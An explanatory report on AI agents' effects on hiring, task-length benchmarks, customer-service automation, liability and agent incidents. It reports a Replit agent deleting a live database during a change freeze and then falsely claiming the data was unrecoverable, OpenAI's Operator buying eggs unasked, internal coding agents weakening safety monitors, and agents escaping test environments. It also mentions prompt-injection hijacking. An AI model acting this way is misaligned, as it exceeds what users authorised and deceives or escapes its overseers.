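| Agent use, allowing for general AI use | −2.47% | −2.96% |
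| General AI use, allowing for agent use | +0.78% (could be chance) | −0.46% (could be chance) |

When Borri and colleagues controlled for agent use, general AI use no longer predicted job advertisements. The two measures have a correlation of about 0.6, so the result depends on companies where they differ.

A company that was already planning to hire less might have seen its share price rise on news about AI. To reduce this problem, Borri and colleagues also fixed each company's exposure at its level just before 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0. Before that date, growth in job advertisements did not differ significantly between more and less exposed companies. Over the next six months, it was 4.73% lower for each standard deviation of exposure. After allowing for general AI use, the difference was about 4.15%, or 82 fewer advertisements out of roughly 2,000 at an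 average company.

The decline was concentrated in jobs below senior level. After the same adjustment, advertisements for non-senior jobs grew by 4.54% less, while the estimate for senior jobs was close to zero. Advertisements that asked for at least six years' experience showed no significant decline, and neither did those that mentioned using AI tools, although the latter made up only 2.3% of the total. Advertised pay did not fall.

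### Does the share-price measure capture agents?

Because b is estimated from 26 weekly share movements, it is imprecise. Random error of this kind usually hides a real relation rather than creating a false one. The main worry is that b may measure something else that moved share prices in the same weeks.

Borri and colleagues checked this against what companies told investors. A company one standard deviation more exposed was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in its official filings over the next six months, against an average likelihood of 5.5%. General AI exposure did not predict such mentions. The measure therefore contains some information about agents, but it explains almost none of the differences between companies' filings.

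The pattern across industries is odd if agents caused the declines. Programmers were among the earliest and heaviest users of agents, yet the estimate for technology and telecoms companies was small and could be due to chance. The largest fall was in health care. Advertisements for production and transport jobs fell about as much as those for sales and office jobs, though software agents can't do physical work such as driving a lorry. Occupations with high exposure scores did not show consistently larger declines than the rest. A company that saves on office staff might also open fewer warehouses, but a simpler explanation is that the measure partly reflects business conditions that have little to do with agents.

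The period used for the Claude Code comparison is another weak point. The 26 weeks before the release ran from spring to September 2025, when agents produced a small share of OpenRouter's traffic. Agentic tokens jumped from 0.6 trillion in April to 1.5 trillion in May, then dropped to 0.8 trillion in June. OpenRouter carries 2% of the world's tokens, so a few large customers or a change in one popular program could cause swings like these. It is hard to know whether investors were reacting to the same thing.

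Exposure to agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, had no relation to job advertisements. The whole effect came from agents built on closed models such as Claude and GPT. Closed models may have been the only ones good enough to replace staff. But their use also rises with well-publicised releases, which could move share prices through general excitement about AI. Adjusting for general AI use should remove much of the effect of that excitement, though probably not all of it.

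Interest rates are less of a problem here than in the payroll study, because Borri and colleagues compare companies in the same month and industry. But a company with large debts may still react more to a rate change than a competitor with less debt.

Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring. A company can fill several posts from one advertisement, promote someone without advertising, or advertise less because fewer people are leaving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more advertisements for jobs they are less serious about filling, so the connection between advertisements and hiring may be changing. The estimates compare companies with one another. In the six months after the release, advertisements fell by about 6% at the most exposed quarter of companies and rose by about 1% at the least exposed quarter. If some work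 moved from the first group to the second, the gap between them overstates how many openings the economy lost.

### A separate effect or a later stage of the same one

Borri and colleagues have two good reasons to treat agents as a separate cause. Like general AI use, exposure to tokens that did not involve a tool call generally failed to predict job advertisements. The occupational scores for language models also failed to predict them. If agents were only a stronger version of ChatGPT, we would expect advertisements to fall most in the occupations where ChatGPT was most useful.

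Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on the same day as a new language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a comparison before and after that date can't separate the effect of agent software from the effect of a better generative model inside it. Counts of agentic tokens have the same problem, since the tokens come from generative models and the counts rise when those models improve. If a company stops having an employee paste a chatbot's answers into a spreadsheet and lets the model fill it in, its use is counted as agentic rather than as chatbot use, even though it is automating much the same task.

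The affected workers are similar in both studies. Employment was falling among young people in exposed occupations long before agents spread, and when job advertisements fell later, senior jobs were again unaffected. Comparing occupations might not separate the effects of predictive AI from those of later waves either. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced their exposure score with the 2018 machine-learning score, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed.

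The payroll gap gives a rough check on timing. It reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or almost half a percentage point a month. Over the next 11 months, it widened by 4 points, or slightly over a third of a point a month, while agents went from under a tenth of OpenRouter's traffic to nearly two thirds. Up to June 2026, young workers in exposed jobs were therefore not falling behind any faster than when chatbots were the newest AI tools at work. An effect of agents could still appear later, because slower hiring takes time to reduce the number of people on a payroll.

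## Tests and incident records: agents that work without supervision

Researchers test which tasks an agent can finish without supervision by giving it a task, leaving it alone and checking the result. Job advertisements can't show this because they only show how many people companies want to hire. The trials of developers using coding agents can't either, because a person was there to correct the agent. Some companies have also let agents deal with customers unsupervised, but they checked the results less carefully than researchers do.

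### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, which ran the trials with experienced programmers, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

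The calculation assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In simplified form,

odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ

Here h is the horizon, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 27 hours and k is 1. The model then has even odds of completing a 27-hour task and 4-to-1 odds, or an 80% chance, of completing a 6.75-hour task. It reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

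When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

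METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is better established than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR normally treats its figures for how long tasks take humans as exact, although some rest on a few attempts and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be biased if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional.

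In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR, where she works, estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The plausible range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older task set contained few very long tasks. The new tasks were meant to help with this.

The same increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look faster than it was, but today's horizons are well above that range.

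The more serious limitation is the choice of tasks. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning on problems that software can mark, such as whether code passes its tests. Much office work can't be marked this way. METR has added some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving at tasks that call for judgement too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

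### Work that researchers delegate at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks for its own staff without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share was 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35%, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

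These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. Fitting METR's formula, with 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours taken as typical of the two groups, gives an October horizon of about 2.2 hours, a twelfth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. On this evidence, agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than in tests, but they are not improving much more slowly. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, the figures understate the progress.

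Ramez Naam, a technology writer, draws a harsher conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares horizons at 80% success and calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also thinks the gap is widening. He infers his benchmark figures from the models' scores on a broader index of capability rather than measuring them directly.

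The choice of 80% also makes a large difference. In OpenAI's October figures, success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the data. That figure may have little to do with task length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If a fifth of delegated tasks are impossible as described, no agent can reach 80% at any length, a problem Naam discusses among the objections to his essay. A manager who wants to rely on an agent without checking its work still has reason to prefer Naam's measure, because she needs to know how often the agent fails, whatever the cause.

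Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agent had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

Both sets of figures mostly concern programming and AI research. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues published in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. They collected 240 finished projects from freelancers, including architectural drawings, product videos, games and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges assessed whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

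The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Judges found broken files, missing parts and poor work. Agents have improved so much since late 2025 that this figure is no longer a guide to what they can do. It does show that time horizons measured on software tasks can be misleading for other kinds of work. The best models METR measured that autumn had horizons of two hours or more, yet agents failed nearly every project, including many short ones, partly because a drawing, unlike code, can't be run through a test and corrected.

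In a more recent test, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that score highest on its general index of AI capability. The test covered only one employer, a small research organisation, but the judges knew exactly what they needed from the work.

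### Why a success rate is not a number of jobs

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. A test can overstate the effect on jobs because someone has already turned the work into complete instructions. For example, the *Remote Labor Index* left out projects that required talking with the client, although finding out what a client wants may be half of a designer's job.

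A test can also understate an agent's effect, because an agent that often fails may still save much of the labour. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours and an agent does it correctly half the time. If she can check the result in one hour and redoes the failures herself, she spends 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 hours on average, 40% less than without the agent. If checking takes six hours, she spends 11 hours on average, more than if she had done the task herself. So the time needed for checking can matter as much as the success rate, and none of these tests measures it.

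Price is also an obstacle to using agents. OpenAI valued the median researcher's daily use of agents in October at $2,400 at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. That may be a bargain for an AI researcher, but few employers would pay it to replace a clerk. Clerical tasks need far less computing, however, and prices are falling quickly, so the obstacle is probably temporary.

### Three companies that replaced customer-service staff

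Companies began trying unsupervised agents in customer service early on because they receive so many similar requests. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant could answer questions and handle refunds, cancellations and disputes. Klarna said that it was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff, and that it settled requests in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

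The comparison of times may overstate the software's speed advantage. The assistant handled two thirds of the chats, and if these were the easier ones, people would also have finished them in less than 11 minutes. Klarna didn't assign customers at random, unlike the Alibaba trial, which randomly assigned staff.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The change was small, though many reports called it a reversal. Klarna started with a pilot of remote workers on flexible hours and kept the assistant. In November 2025 it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Outside contractors had done much of the human work, so Klarna's own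 headcount would not include everyone who lost work.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told 45 customer-service employees that it no longer needed their jobs because a new voice bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. That is about 44 calls a week for each job, or nine a day, which seems few for a full-time phone worker. The employees' union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs had not been redundant and let the employees keep them.

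The change has been larger at Salesforce. Marc Benioff said in September 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because its agents now handled so many of the conversations. The company said it had stopped filling support vacancies and had moved hundreds of people into other departments, such as sales, so the loss of about 4,000 support jobs does not mean that 4,000 people were dismissed. Salesforce also sells these agents, so a dramatic figure helps to advertise them.

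### Layoffs blamed on AI

Employers announced 1.2 million job cuts in the United States in 2025 and gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 of them, or under 5%, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The reasons employers give may not be the real ones. A company with disappointing sales may prefer to tell investors that it has become more efficient, and a company that fears bad publicity may leave AI out. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it. None said yes in the first months, but they had little to gain from telling a government office that machines were replacing people.

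A company's statement isn't enough to show that AI caused a layoff. The agent must be doing the work that the employees did, at a quality the company can accept, and the company must not have been about to cut the jobs anyway. At Commonwealth Bank, the union made the bank defend its claim, which failed because the agent wasn't doing the employees' work. At Klarna and Salesforce, the agents clearly do a great deal of work, but both companies had other reasons to want fewer staff after years of rapid hiring, and no outsider can say how many of the jobs would have survived without the software. The study of agent exposure and job advertisements has a comparison group, which these cases lack, but it doesn't record what any agent did.

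### A deleted database and a dozen eggs

Two incidents from 2025 in which an agent did harm directly are well documented, because the user in each published what happened.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. It then produced messages wrongly stating that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin later recovered the data himself.

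Lemkin had authorised the agent to build the application and had told it in writing not to change anything. Replit had given it access to the live database, and Lemkin's instructions were the only safeguard against the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund, but Lemkin was not compensated for the days he lost. The company also began to separate live databases from development copies.

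In the other case, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. This was in February 2025. Operator bought a dozen eggs through the delivery service Instacart for $31.43, including fees and a tip, and charged them to Fowler's credit card. He had given it access to his account but had not asked it to buy anything. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask the user for confirmation before any purchase and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

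The details of these cases are public because the sums were small and the victims were people with an audience. A company whose agent deletes a customer's records has good reason to settle quietly. These cases therefore show that such failures happen, but nobody can use them to calculate how often.

### Whether risk rises with the control people give up

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as users give an agent more control. All four work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They rank systems by how much the model determines what a program does. The phone company examples in this table are invented.

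| Level | What the model controls | At the phone company |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own text | Drafts an apology |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | Sends a complaint to billing or to technical support |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what details | Fills in and submits a refund |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Works through the complaint until it is settled |
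| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a program that changes accounts |

Mistakes can accumulate when an agent works without supervision. If an agent takes 20 steps, each correct 99% of the time, and nothing catches an error, the whole job is right only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). An inaccurate model at the lowest level of autonomy produces a bad paragraph, but at higher levels it can use the wrong tool and base its next steps on the result. Outsiders can also hijack an agent, for instance with hidden instructions that make it send out confidential files, which a thief could use to damage the victim's reputation or choose the next target. People who trust the agent too much are slower to notice these problems.

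Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy also has benefits. An agent that needs less guidance is more useful, particularly to someone who can't easily do the task, and it doesn't get hungry or tired and treat customers worse as a result. The researchers want developers to stick to semi-autonomous systems and avoid only the top level of autonomy, where an agent can write and run code beyond preset limits.

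The ranking is based on product descriptions, surveys and earlier research rather than accident counts. It is persuasive when agents differ only in autonomy, but in practice what an agent can access matters at least as much. A fully autonomous agent on an isolated test computer can do little damage, while a less autonomous agent can empty a bank account with a single tool call. The paper's table and text also define the top level differently. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, which puts them at the top level according to the table, but not according to the text if someone has limited what the code may access.

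Supporters of agents can argue that limits and approvals contain the danger. If the phone company caps refunds at $50, 100 mistaken refunds cost at most $5,000, however badly the model reasons. Mitchell and colleagues would largely welcome this argument, since they favour keeping some human control, so the disagreement is about whether the controls work.

The incidents suggest that whether a control works depends on where it is applied. Lemkin's freeze was a sentence in the agent's instructions, and Operator's confirmation step depended on the model recognising a purchase. Both relied on the system they were supposed to restrain. A spending cap in the payment software, or a database password that the agent doesn't have, works even when the model is wrong. The agent must also be unable to change these controls. EconoTimes reports that, by OpenAI's own account of 20 October 2026, two of the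 company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

Approvals also work only if a person reads the requests. An employee who approves 300 refunds a day will soon approve them without looking, much as readers of chatbot drafts stop noticing mistakes. A company can require approval only for the few actions that are expensive or impossible to undo, but then most of the agent's work goes unsupervised again.

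### A map of imagined risks

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, from August 2026, sorted 8,356 risk scenarios generated by GPT-4o mini into 15 categories. If supervision made agents safe, the risks should be concentrated where agents work alone, but the paper found nearly the opposite.

Mistaken actions by agents made up 30.6% of the scenarios and included the most severe ones. Loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee the agent made up 21.3%. Scenarios in both categories mostly involved an agent that helps a worker. Scenarios in which an agent replaced the worker more often led to failed operations and financial losses. The harm therefore tends to fall on employees when they work with an agent and on the organisation when an agent replaces them.

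Forty-five workers rated 450 of the scenarios from their own occupations, giving them an average plausibility of 4.03 out of 5. A second language model rated the full set at 4.81. But the instructions told GPT-4o mini to consider how people interact with agents, so it is less surprising that so many of the imagined risks arose in those interactions. To build the categories, the researchers also added 222 reported incidents and 11 failures from a test of several agents working together, but these real cases were under 3% of the total.

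The map therefore doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because one deleted database can do more harm than the fading skills in a hundred scenarios combined. But it does show a problem with their preferred solution, because a worker who has relied on an agent for years may no longer be able to supervise it. People who built websites with an agent in the experiment understood the code less well afterwards, which supports this concern, but the experiment was far too short to settle the matter.

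### Who is liable

An agent can't own property or be sued, so responsibility for what it does falls on a person or company. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could fly first and claim a discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. By the same reasoning, a phone company would be responsible if its agent wrongly cancelled a customer's contract.

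The law is less helpful to people harmed by an agent they use themselves. Most American states have adopted a model law from 1999 under which an electronic agent can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the contract. Instacart could reasonably have insisted on payment for Fowler's eggs. A user's ability to recover the money from the developer depends mainly on their contract, and software companies' standard terms usually limit what the company owes. Someone with no contract, such as an executive whose details were in Lemkin's database, would normally have to prove that Lemkin or Replit had been careless, which is difficult when neither can explain why the model produced the command.

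European consumers will soon find it somewhat easier to claim compensation. A revised directive on product liability treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect and the damage but not carelessness. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and covers the destruction of personal data, but not of data used for work. It would not have helped Lemkin. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

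Governments can also act without waiting for a victim. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments, EconoTimes reports. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards.

The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would move much of the cost from the business that uses an agent to the company that built the model. An executive listed in the deleted database could then seek damages from the developer. Lemkin and Fowler probably could not, because they were users, not third parties. One argument for making developers pay is that they can improve a model for everyone at once. But Replit chose to give its agent access to live data, and companies like Replit would have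 less reason to be careful if only the developer of the underlying model were liable. The draft has one Republican backer, and even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
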